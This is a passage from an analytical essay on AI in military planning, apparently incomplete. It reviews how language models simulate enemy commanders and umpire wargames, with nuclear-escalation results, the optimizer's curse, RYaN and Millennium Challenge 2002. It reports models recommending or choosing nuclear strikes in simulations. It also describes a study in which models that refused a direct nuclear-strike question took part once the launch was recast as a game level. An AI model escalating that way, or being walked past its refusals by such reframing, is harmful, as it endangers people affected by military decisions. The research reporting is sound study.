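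In the British trial, the agent did find parties that experienced planners had missed, but it had been assigned to look for them. A staff could therefore ask its adviser in every mission analysis who else has an interest and what they might do. It would also help to ask in a fresh session that does not include the staff's own draft. Researchers could test this cheaply by running the July exercise a hundred times with several current models, with and without the extra question, and counting how often Taiwan comes up.

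### Problems without precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf make the stronger claim that language models cannot reason about unprecedented situations at all. If they are right, the options AI proposes will fail in the wars where planners most need help, because each major war brings something the last one did not.

AI models can do more than copy existing answers, since in 2026 they solved or helped to solve two mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July another AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao,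 a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Most military originality consists of combining known techniques in a new way, so a sceptic's objection that the proofs do the same would be weak. Feints, river crossings and surprise are all ancient, and a brilliant plan usually arranges familiar parts in a way the enemy did not expect.

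The better reply is that military plans are harder to check than mathematical results. Tao also noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. In mathematics an AI can fail a thousand times with little harm, because one success is enough and experts or a computer can recognise it. Developers can also train models on large numbers of problems that a computer can mark. Military planners have no comparable way to check a plan, because each campaign happened once and nobody can rerun it to see whether the plan the commander rejected would have done better. They can use a simulation instead, but IFPV's plans showed how much the results depend on the simulated enemy.

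So the success in mathematics probably carries over only to some parts of a plan. An AI might find a way no engineer had thought of to get two divisions across the river in one night. The engineers could check it against their bridging tables and march rates, even if nobody had ever done it. But if the same plan relies on the enemy general mistaking the feint for the main attack, the staff has no such check, even if the AI is the better judge of him.

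Human planners can't look up the right answers to such questions either, so this is no reason to prefer their guesses, but predictions should be scored where possible. In an exercise with a human red cell, the staff and the AI could each write down in advance where the red cell will send its reserve, and the umpires could record who was right. After a few dozen exercises, a headquarters would know something about how well its AI adviser judges human opponents, although officers playing the enemy may not act as the real enemy would.

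## How AI simulates an adversary, and how lifelike the result is

The enemy general near the rail junction can send his reserve north, send it south or hold it back. Programmers have four main ways to simulate his choice. They can write rules based on his doctrine, search for his best reply to each plan, let a program learn by playing against itself, or tell a language model to play his part. Each method rests on a different assumption about him, and a staff has to know that assumption before it can judge how far to trust the simulated moves.

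### Four ways to build an enemy

The oldest method is to write rules for the simulated enemy. Analysts study the enemy's manuals and exercises and turn what they learn into instructions, such as "reinforce the shorter route unless its bridges are down". *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) mentions an early system from the 1980s, built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which sets of expert rules could replace human players. Officers can read and dispute every rule. The method assumes that the enemy follows his manuals and that the analysts have understood them. If the corps does something the rules don't cover, such as landing troops by helicopter on the junction, the simulated general may not respond sensibly.

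Game theory ignores the manuals and asks what a clever enemy would do. Suppose the planners estimate the corps's chance of taking the junction like this:

| | Reserve goes north | Reserve goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Corps attacks north | 30% | 80% |
| Corps attacks south | 70% | 40% |

If the corps were certain to attack south, the enemy would put his reserve there and hold the corps to a 40% chance of success. The corps does better by being unpredictable. If it attacks north with probability p, its chance of success is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) when the reserve goes north and 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) when the reserve goes south. The two are equal when p is 3/8, and the corps then succeeds 55% of the time wherever the reserve goes. By the same reasoning, the enemy should send his reserve north half the time. But he will behave like this only if he shares the planners' estimates and cares only about the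 junction. The calculation does not apply to a general who overrates his southern defences, or whose president has told him to save the reserve at all costs.

A real campaign offers far too many moves to list in a table, so software samples some of them. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tried this on 50 invented scenarios, including naval interdiction and a humanitarian evacuation. The friendly side, Blue, kept one plan throughout. A program drew random plans for the enemy, Red, and kept the one that scored highest on 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r, where e is effectiveness, c is cost and r is risk. Blue won 46 of the 50 simulated battles when the program drew one Red plan, and 41 when it chose the best of eight. Blue's advantage shrank further with sixteen. A staff that tests each option against only one enemy reply will therefore tend to overrate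 its options.

This simulated enemy is crude, however. The formula scores each side's plan separately and then compares the two scores, so a reserve that marches to the wrong route could score as well as one that marches to the right one. Vidra and colleagues also found that a setting meant to favour one side in a scenario had no effect, because their program stored it but never used it. They could find and repair this fault because every step of their test is open to inspection, which may not be true of a product that a headquarters buys.

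In self-play, a program plays both sides of a simulated war over and over and learns from what wins. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way. The method can produce a formidable opponent, but not one that reflects a particular country or its history. It assumes that the enemy plays about as well as the program and that the simulation is accurate in every way that matters. For example, if the simulation lets tanks cross a marsh where real tanks would sink, the program will eventually send them across it.

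Using a language model is the cheapest way to simulate an enemy general, but also the hardest to inspect. The model needs only a written description of who he is, what he wants and what he knows. It answers in prose, so it can offer a ceasefire or bribe a bridge guard even if no programmer thought of either. The small model that Hogan and Brennen recommend for their system, Snow Globe, runs on a gaming laptop. The method assumes that the model's training text contains something about how such a general decides, and that a description of him is enough to bring it out.

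### One turn of a game between language models

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* describes such a game in detail. Language models lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Turn 19 of a game between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash went as follows.

Each model first received a briefing on its leader's character, its forces and the crisis. In this scenario, the briefing stated to both sides that the enemy meant to overthrow their government, that the game would end after 20 turns, and that "all options must be considered" because the alternative was national annihilation. The models also received information on who was gaining ground, and on what the opponent had announced and actually done in each of the last five turns.

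Each model then privately assessed the situation, judged how honest its opponent was and predicted the opponent's next move. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had a record of not doing what it announced, and predicted an all-out conventional offensive.

For its move, each model chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

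A program with fixed rules adjudicated the moves. The side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and both sides lose forces. Moves at the nuclear level also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes them one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. On this turn, an accident turned GPT-5.2's limited strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program normally puts both moves and the new balance into the next briefing, but this attack ended the game.

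In Snow Globe, players write their own plans instead of choosing from a menu, and another language model replaces the table of results. It receives both plans with the instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative". Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it produce events that no player had ordered, such as riots. They argue that a model's tendency to make things up, a fault in almost every other use, is useful here. Matlin warns that the same tendency could lead an AI umpire to escalate a crisis by itself.

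### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The same model played all eight countries in each game. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

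No model significantly reduced tensions during the games, even in the scenario that began without a crisis, and all of them built up their armed forces. The models differed greatly in how far they escalated. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without a crisis, only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but because eight countries acted every day, that came to slightly more than one per game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

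Nobody played this game with people, so we can't tell from its results whether the models were more warlike than officers would have been. *Human vs. Machine* makes that comparison for a different game, in which 107 national security experts in 21 teams advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it killed Chinese militiamen by mistake. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams of advisers in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to discuss the matter.

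It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the advisers as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is a problem for anyone building a red cell, because a model that plays both the same way is unlikely to distinguish a cautious enemy general from a reckless one. Hogan and Brennen got a different result with Snow Globe, in a game where two leaders disputed a province. Each leader was either a dove, whose goal was to avoid war under any circumstances, or a hawk. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 games between two doves, four of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks.

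The two results may be compatible. Snow Globe's hawks were instructed to reach their goal "even if it requires starting a war", which describes a policy rather than a personality. Perhaps language models follow a stated goal more readily than they act out a character. That would be the opposite of what an intelligence staff needs, since it can often learn something about a general's character but rarely sees his orders.

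*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used a slightly changed version of the Taiwan game without the list of actions. The researchers asked five models for advice in their own words, 20 times in each trial, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0 on their scale, texts with words replaced by synonyms about 0.08, and unrelated texts about 1. They counted 0.25 or more as a substantive difference. All five models gave substantively different answers from one attempt to the next, GPT-4 most of all. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the software's built-in randomness did.

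Some variation is useful in a red cell, because a real general might do several things and the corps staff needs to see them. But it should come from the general's circumstances. If the simulated general counterattacks because an officer typed "troops" instead of "forces", the staff learns nothing about the real one. A staff can guard against this with little effort by running the same briefing in several wordings and relying only on moves that appear in most of them.

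### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

Payne used much newer models than those of 2024. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use.

That figure has become the best-known result in the field, but it may somewhat overstate the share of games in which somebody fired a nuclear weapon. It includes every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those moves are threats rather than strikes. Claude described one such threat against enemy cities as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser strikes or threats into all-out war.

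No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, on the menu. Nuclear threats and strikes made opponents back down only 25% of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. This is a reason not to certify a model as restrained after testing it in only one kind of crisis. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not have caused the change. In one of those scenarios, both leaders were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A human officer might well draw the same conclusion from that briefing.

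The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more violent move gained territory, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a further reason to use one. The models were not shown the numbers behind these rules, but after every turn they were shown who had gained territory. Conceding only lost territory, and the scoring did not reward peace for its own sake, so the models' refusal to concede may have been sensible play. In the AI-only games that RUSI describes, the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining, whereas every game under Payne's rules had a winner.

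Payne also measured how well the models predicted each other's moves. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, on a ladder that runs up to 1,000. That margin is wide enough that a forecast would have counted as accurate even if it confused a formal diplomatic protest (3) with a border incursion (50). In 6% to 11% of forecasts, depending on the model, the opponent's move was at least 200 points more violent than predicted.

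### Training text, goals or menus?

League and Dawson expected the same bloodshed when they ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, have a bitter border dispute. In the first version, each side set its own aims, and the crisis ended with nothing worse than nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides settled without even a demonstration. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and both the crisis and the use of nuclear weapons escalated out of control.

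The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | How players move | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Menu of 27 | National aims, some in conflict | No nuclear use by GPT-4 or Claude 2, occasional use by others |
| Hogan and Brennen | Own words | Avoid war, or win even at the price of war | Armed conflict in 1, 4 or 14 of 20 games |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Menu of 30 | Prevail in a crisis that the rules score by territory | Tactical nuclear level in 95% of games |
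| League and Dawson, first two versions | Own words | Players set their own | Peaceful ways out |
| League and Dawson, third version | Own words | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

One explanation is the training text. Panda and Reddie argue that what language models have read about nuclear strategy is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies", with much less on how crises calm down. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024 as a hypothesis for others to test. It is plausible, since scholars write far more about July 1914 than about crises that fizzled out. But League and Dawson did not retrain the models between their peaceful games and their nuclear one, and the models turned violent only after their goal changed.

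*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) offers some evidence that both training and instructions affect how a model behaves. Eight recent models played a simulated crisis over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. The three Chinese models also behaved differently from the five Western ones. Different training text could explain this difference, but so could how companies tune their models afterwards.

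Giving models a menu of options may also make them more likely to choose nuclear weapons. Ten of Payne's 30 options involve nuclear weapons, and every model was shown them on every turn, whereas a player who writes freely has to think of them first. A menu can also make a grave decision look like an ordinary move. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the launch was presented as level 10 on a pressure scale in an academic game. Still, a menu is not enough by itself, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 had nuclear attack on their list in 2024 and never chose it.

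League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. Some newer designs also fail to separate possible causes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents the same crisis with and without extra sentences, but those sentences both describe a threat to the state's survival and mention a nuclear strike as a possible response. If models escalate more after reading them, either addition could be the reason.

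An experiment to separate the three explanations would have to change one thing at a time. Researchers could take a single model whose weights are public and train two copies further, one on histories of coercion and deterrence, the other on histories of crises that diplomats resolved. Each copy would play Red in the border dispute, with or without the order to settle it on Red's terms, and either choosing moves from a menu or writing its own. Playing each of the eight versions 50 times would take 400 games. The scenario, the umpire and Blue would stay the same. Judges who did not know which version they were reading would place the free-form moves on the same ladder as the menu.

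If goals cause the violence, it should rise when Red has an order, with or without a menu. If menus cause it, it should rise when Red has a menu, with or without an order. If the training text causes it, the two copies of the model should differ when everything else is equal, although extra training is only a rough substitute for changing the original training text. The causes could also combine. For example, a player may choose a nuclear option from a menu only if it would serve the player's goal, and only a design with all eight versions would show that. Some teams of officers should play as well, because people ordered to settle a dispute on their own terms may also escalate.

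Even if the goal turns out to explain most of the simulated enemy's behavior, staffs will have trouble setting it. A red cell needs an objective to be useful, because real enemies have them. The corps staff therefore has to tell the simulated general what he wants, which may be what it knows least about him. If one sentence about his aims can turn a peaceful game into a nuclear one, the intelligence officer who writes it has more influence over the result than whoever chooses the model.

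### How often an AI umpire changes its rulings

The umpire's rulings can also change from one run to the next. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how often this happens in an exercise about an AI security incident. The exercise had seven roles, including an AI company, a regulator and the investigators, and players took 378 actions across nine games. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the umpire set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire.

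In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, that claim set a target of 9 and good arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded with 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target by its own judgement, it chose 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Epstein then had the same AI umpires rule on everything a second time. When the umpire started from the rulebook's target number and could adjust it, Anthropic's Opus 5 reversed 3% of outcomes and Gemini 6%. When the umpire set the target number freely, Opus reversed 16% and Gemini 14%. Replacing one model with the other added only about three percentage points to the reversal rate, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. A headquarters choosing an AI umpire should therefore give more thought to how much freedom it has than to which company made it.

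Suppose the corps' wargame contains twenty rulings, such as whether the bridges survive and how long the reserve takes to arrive. At these rates, a free AI umpire would decide about three of them differently on a second run, and an AI umpire that started from a table would decide about one differently. The effect on the whole game could be larger or smaller than these counts suggest. If the first morning's ruling on the bridges changes, everyone's later moves change too. Epstein deliberately excluded this effect by keeping the players' actions fixed.

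A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes rose by only eight. Checking the total number of successes would therefore not reveal how many outcomes had changed. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared depended on the umpire. A staff that concludes from a wargame that the northern route works should know how many rulings that conclusion depends on, and have the umpire make those rulings again.

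An umpire that always rules that the bridges survive is consistent but may be wrong every time. The rulebook in this exercise took its target from the player's own claim, so it always rewarded overconfidence. A military table based on engineering data would be a better source. Epstein tested no human umpires, who probably also contradict themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI umpire is less consistent than the officer it would replace.

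### Lifelike by what standard?

People who call a simulated enemy realistic may mean that it plays as human players do, that it follows the real enemy's doctrine, or that it predicts what that enemy will do. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

Researchers have most directly tested whether models act like human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, two older models matched the experts on roughly half the actions. But both the models and the experts were advising the American president, while the researchers scripted China's behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a model would play China, which is what an American red cell needs it to do. Panda and Reddie object that games played only between models offer even less evidence.

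Tests of whether a simulated enemy follows its doctrine have been weaker. Vidra and colleagues scored Red's plans for clear objectives, balanced forces, supply, pacing and similar qualities, and Red's average rose from 0.72 to 0.75 when the program took doctrine into account in choosing a plan. But they drew these criteria from FM 3-0, a US Army manual, so Red scored higher for planning like an American, which is the mirror-imaging that an AI red cell is supposed to correct. A proper test would mix plans from the actual enemy's exercises with plans from the model and ask experts on that enemy to tell them apart. Even if they couldn't, this would show only that the model can reproduce the enemy's doctrine and peacetime habits, and commanders depart from both when a war goes badly.

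A commander would most like a simulation to predict how a particular enemy will behave. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, partly tests this. It includes 420 questions about opponents' attitudes to risk and reward, drawn from a database of more than 400,000 recorded wargames. The opponents were people and AI programs with habits of their own, so a model's answers about them can be right or wrong. But the players were in a game, and a player who loses a simulated battalion can start again the next day. Payne's forecasts could also be right or wrong, but the opponents were other language models.

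None of these experiments compares a model's predictions with what a real adversary went on to do. Past wars make a poor test because, as with Sicily, a language model's training data probably includes how they ended. Intelligence staffs could instead score forecasts of real events, as a headquarters could do in exercises. Before each naval patrol through disputed waters, the model and a group of analysts would each give the probability that the other side will send ships, send aircraft or only protest. The staff would then score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the better forecaster is the one with the lower average over many patrols. If the model did worse than the analysts, or worse than assuming that the enemy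 will do what he did last time, the staff would have good reason to ignore its forecasts of where he will send his reserve. A good average on patrols would not prove that the model can predict a general in the first week of a war.

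## What goes wrong when a plan is fitted to a simulated adversary

A staff fits its plan to a simulated enemy when it chooses or revises the plan because the plan does well against that enemy. This is good planning if the simulation is accurate, but if it is wrong about the real enemy, the plan will be based on the same mistake and may do worse than one made with no forecast.

### Following a forecast

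In the planners' estimates for the rail junction, the northern attack has a 30% chance of success if the enemy's reserve goes north and 80% if it goes south. For the southern attack, the chances are 70% and 40%. Suppose a simulation forecasts that the reserve will go south with a probability of 0.8. The two routes then promise:

- north: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70
- south: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

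Attacking in the north is the best response to this forecast, meaning the choice with the highest expected result against one particular belief about the enemy. Suppose the simulation has reversed the probabilities, and the general actually sends his reserve north with a probability of 0.8. The northern attack then succeeds only 40% of the time, while the southern one would have succeeded 64% of the time. If he foresees the northern attack, he will certainly send his reserve north, and the corps's chance of success falls to 30%.

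The corps can protect itself by ignoring the forecast. Its guaranteed value, or maximin, is the best result it can secure whatever the enemy does. A commander who must pick one route can guarantee 40% by going south. If he instead chooses at random, going north with the probability of 0.375 worked out earlier, he can guarantee 55%.

With this protection, the commander gives up 15 percentage points if the forecast is right, but gains 15 if it is backwards and 25 if the enemy has foreseen the attack. If he thinks that either the forecast is right or the enemy has foreseen the attack, he should follow the forecast only when he is more than 62.5% sure that it is right.

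Smaller errors do less harm. North remains the better route as long as the reserve is more likely to go south than north. If the true probability that it goes south is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the simulation still leads to the right route, but the attack will succeed 60% of the time instead of the predicted 70%.

Soldiers knew about this problem long before computers made it worse. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) compared game theory with American doctrine, which told commanders to choose the most promising option in view of what the enemy was able to do. He called the doctrine conservative. A commander who applied it strictly here would send the corps south for a guaranteed 40%, even if the staff had good reason to expect the reserve in the south.

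Real intelligence can justify taking more risk. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) uses a 1943 case in which radio intercepts gave the Americans the starting point, destination and date of a Japanese invasion convoy, but not its route. If the corps knew for certain where the reserve was going, it could choose the other route and succeed 70% or 80% of the time. A drone sighting of the reserve on the road is therefore more useful than simulating the enemy general another thousand times.

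### The optimizer's curse

The 30% and 80% are estimates. An AI adviser may produce hundreds of such estimates, one for each option, with some too high and some too low. The option at the top of the list is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the simulation happened to overrate it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. The best option's estimate is right on average, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and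 usually higher.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the options' true chances of success average m = 0.50, with a standard deviation of t = 0.05. The simulation adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of s = 0.10. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed and independent, then:

- average score of the top option = m + e × √(t² + s²)
- average true value of that option = m + e × t² / √(t² + s²)

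Here e is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Options tried | Top score in the simulation | What that option is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The wider search does find better plans. A staff that tries a thousand options gains about five percentage points over one that tries three, which few commanders would turn down. But the simulation shows a gain of 27 points, most of which is error. A commander who believes that figure might accept heavier losses or attack before his reconnaissance is finished.

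Smith and Winkler expect less disappointment when options share their errors. If the simulation overrates the corps's bridging equipment, for example, every northern option gains about equally, so the error does not affect the choice among them. The curse also weakens when options differ greatly in true value, though less than they first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the estimate of average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 of that standard deviation.

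A simulation's errors can also be worse than random, because a search for the best plan can favour plans that exploit them. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into a computer simulation. The first version measured supply lines as straight lines, although convoys cannot drive straight through mountains. A program searching that simulation would tend to favour a plan that supplied its divisions straight over the mountains. Chretien, a retired US Army officer who built wargames, used a thousand simulated campaigns to find such faults, and valued the absurd results more than the win rates.

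### One model on both sides

Suppose the same language model drafts the corps's plan and plays the enemy general. If the model never generates the possibility that the general might blow up the junction himself, the plan will have no response to it and the simulated general will never try it. The plan then gets a high score because the simulation omits the move that would defeat it.

If the drafter and the red cell each overlook one dangerous enemy move in five, and do so independently, they both miss only one in 25. If they are the same model, they may both miss as many as one in five. A model that also serves as umpire can make this worse by ruling that a human player's unexpected move is implausible.

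*Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) treats adjudicating games, playing the red team and generating courses of action as separate applications of automated wargaming. A headquarters with one licence may be tempted to give all three jobs to the same model because it is convenient.

Simulating each option several times and averaging the results reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake in how every run models the enemy general. If the staff simulates each of 100 options four times, it halves the random error, and the top option is really worth about 0.59. Trying 1,000 options once each would take 1,000 games instead of 400, and the top option would be worth only 0.57.

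Letting a simulated enemy criticise the plan may not help much either. In the benchmark that Vidra and colleagues built, five agents proposed plans, simulated opponents attacked them, and the program revised the two most promising. It then chose a revised plan in 76% of scenarios. But the revisions had mainly raised the plans' scores. The chosen plans faced barely less enemy pressure than the shortlist had, and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

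### An enemy who learns the model

Real enemies can study the planner's model. If the corps uses a commercial language model, the enemy may be able to buy the same one and ask it how a corps should take the junction. Even if he doesn't get the exact plan, learning that the model usually recommends the north would be enough to bring the corps down to 30%.

An enemy commander can also try to corrupt the forecast. He might send his reserve south in every exercise for three years, knowing that foreign analysts will record it and their models will learn the habit, and then send it north on the night of the attack. Even an enemy who attempts no deception fights differently after his first defeat, so a simulation built from the first week's fighting may no longer match his behavior.

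### RYaN

The Soviet Union built a computer model of its adversary during the Cold War. In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack, under a collection programme that became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A CIA historical study (1997) concluded that the alarm was closer to genuine fear than to the propaganda some Western observers took it for.

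The KGB, the Soviet security service, had put a related computer model into use in 1979. According to a later reconstruction by American intelligence, the model reportedly combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data to rate Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell to 40, the KGB was to warn the leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security.

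The falling score may well have reflected a real decline. The flaw was the premise that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The 40,000 items could be used to measure how far behind the Soviet Union was, but not to test whether American leaders wanted a nuclear war, so more data made the model more detailed without making the premise more likely to be true.

Human agents collected a separate set of warning signs, which had a similar weakness. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between the KGB and East German intelligence in August 1984. The KGB general warned against being deceived by the West's many measures. He also pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without setting off every indicator. This was reasonable, but it meant that a lack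 of warning signs could not reassure anyone who already expected an attack. By then the KGB had set aside 300 posts for the work.

Outsiders don't know how much RYaN's computer model influenced Soviet leaders. American analysts found no sign that the leaders had tied it to war plans, and they had other reasons for anxiety, including new American missiles in Europe. RYaN is therefore an example of how a bad premise can survive inside an elaborate model, but not evidence that the model brought war closer.

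### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held what Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) calls the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. More than 13,500 people took part in live manoeuvres and computer simulation set in 2007. The American side, Blue, tested "rapid decisive operations", which relied partly on a database of the enemy's strengths, weaknesses and connections. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, Red.

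Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained classified until 2024. Red received an ultimatum, saw a second amphibious group enter the Gulf and struck first, with ships, aircraft and missiles. Blue had warning of the attack. An assessment in mid-July had noted that Red aircraft were training to hit an American target at almost the same moment as surface-launched missiles. The day before the second group arrived, Red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use and saw no reaction.

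The exercise controllers ruled that four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who judged the strike independently had found far heavier losses. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed to continue the exercise. He also records that a fault in the simulation favoured Red by preventing Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer discounted every hit by those missiles, he removed only one ship from his list of losses.

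From 29 July the controllers increasingly directed Red's forces themselves. Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland, but the exercise director refused because this did not fit the "persona" written for his character. Van Riper replied that it clearly did. On 5 August, when Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two of them.

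The controllers had also adopted Blue's picture of the enemy. Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and his airfields controlled take-offs with lights instead of radio. But the controllers assumed in their communications model that he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could monitor, once Blue destroyed part of his network. Blue's database already described how he worked, but the controllers had not used it, so better data would not have helped. They dropped this "mirror image" of Red only after detailed briefings.

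Van Riper was an aggrieved player who saw the exercise from one side. The controllers also had practical reasons to intervene, because paratroopers and ships were waiting to carry out live manoeuvres on fixed dates. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, said that some constraints on Red were needed to conduct the experiment. It was sensible to refloat the fleet so that thousands of people could go on training, but the results after 29 July were poor evidence that Blue's ideas would work against an enemy free to resist them. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

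Japanese umpires had protected a favoured plan in the same way before the Battle of Midway. They cancelled the sinking of several carriers in a war game, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). Software caused neither failure, but it could make the same failure harder to notice, because a staff that rewrites a simulated general's persona has no human opponent to object.

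### Using more than one enemy

The simplest remedy is to test a plan against several adversary models. Suppose a set of doctrinal rules gives an 80% chance that the reserve goes south, a game-theory program gives 50% and a language model gives 20%. The northern attack then has an estimated 70%, 55% or 40% chance of success, and the southern one 46%, 55% or 64%. The southern attack has the better worst case, at 46% against 40%. The models' disagreement is also a reason to send a reconnaissance flight to check the reserve's likely route.

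Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Three language models trained on much the same text may all send the reserve south for the same bad reason. Models built on different principles are a better test, but their builders may still share a belief about the enemy, as Blue and the controllers did in 2002.

A robust choice does tolerably well against each of these enemies. Choosing between the routes at random is an example, though few commanders will want to tell a division that its route was picked that way. The corps could get a similar benefit by preparing both routes and waiting for the enemy to commit its reserve. This takes extra bridging equipment and fuel, and it fails if the enemy waits too.

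The commander can also compromise by going north with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.375. He then succeeds 58% of the time if the simulation's forecast is right, and he can still guarantee 50%. Either guarantee holds only for the enemy moves in the table. If the enemy can also blow up the junction and leave the corps a 10% chance by either route, the guarantee drops to 10% whatever the corps does. A staff that plans only for the worst case then has no reason to prefer one route to the other, and may end up recommending no attack at all.

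### Discounting the score

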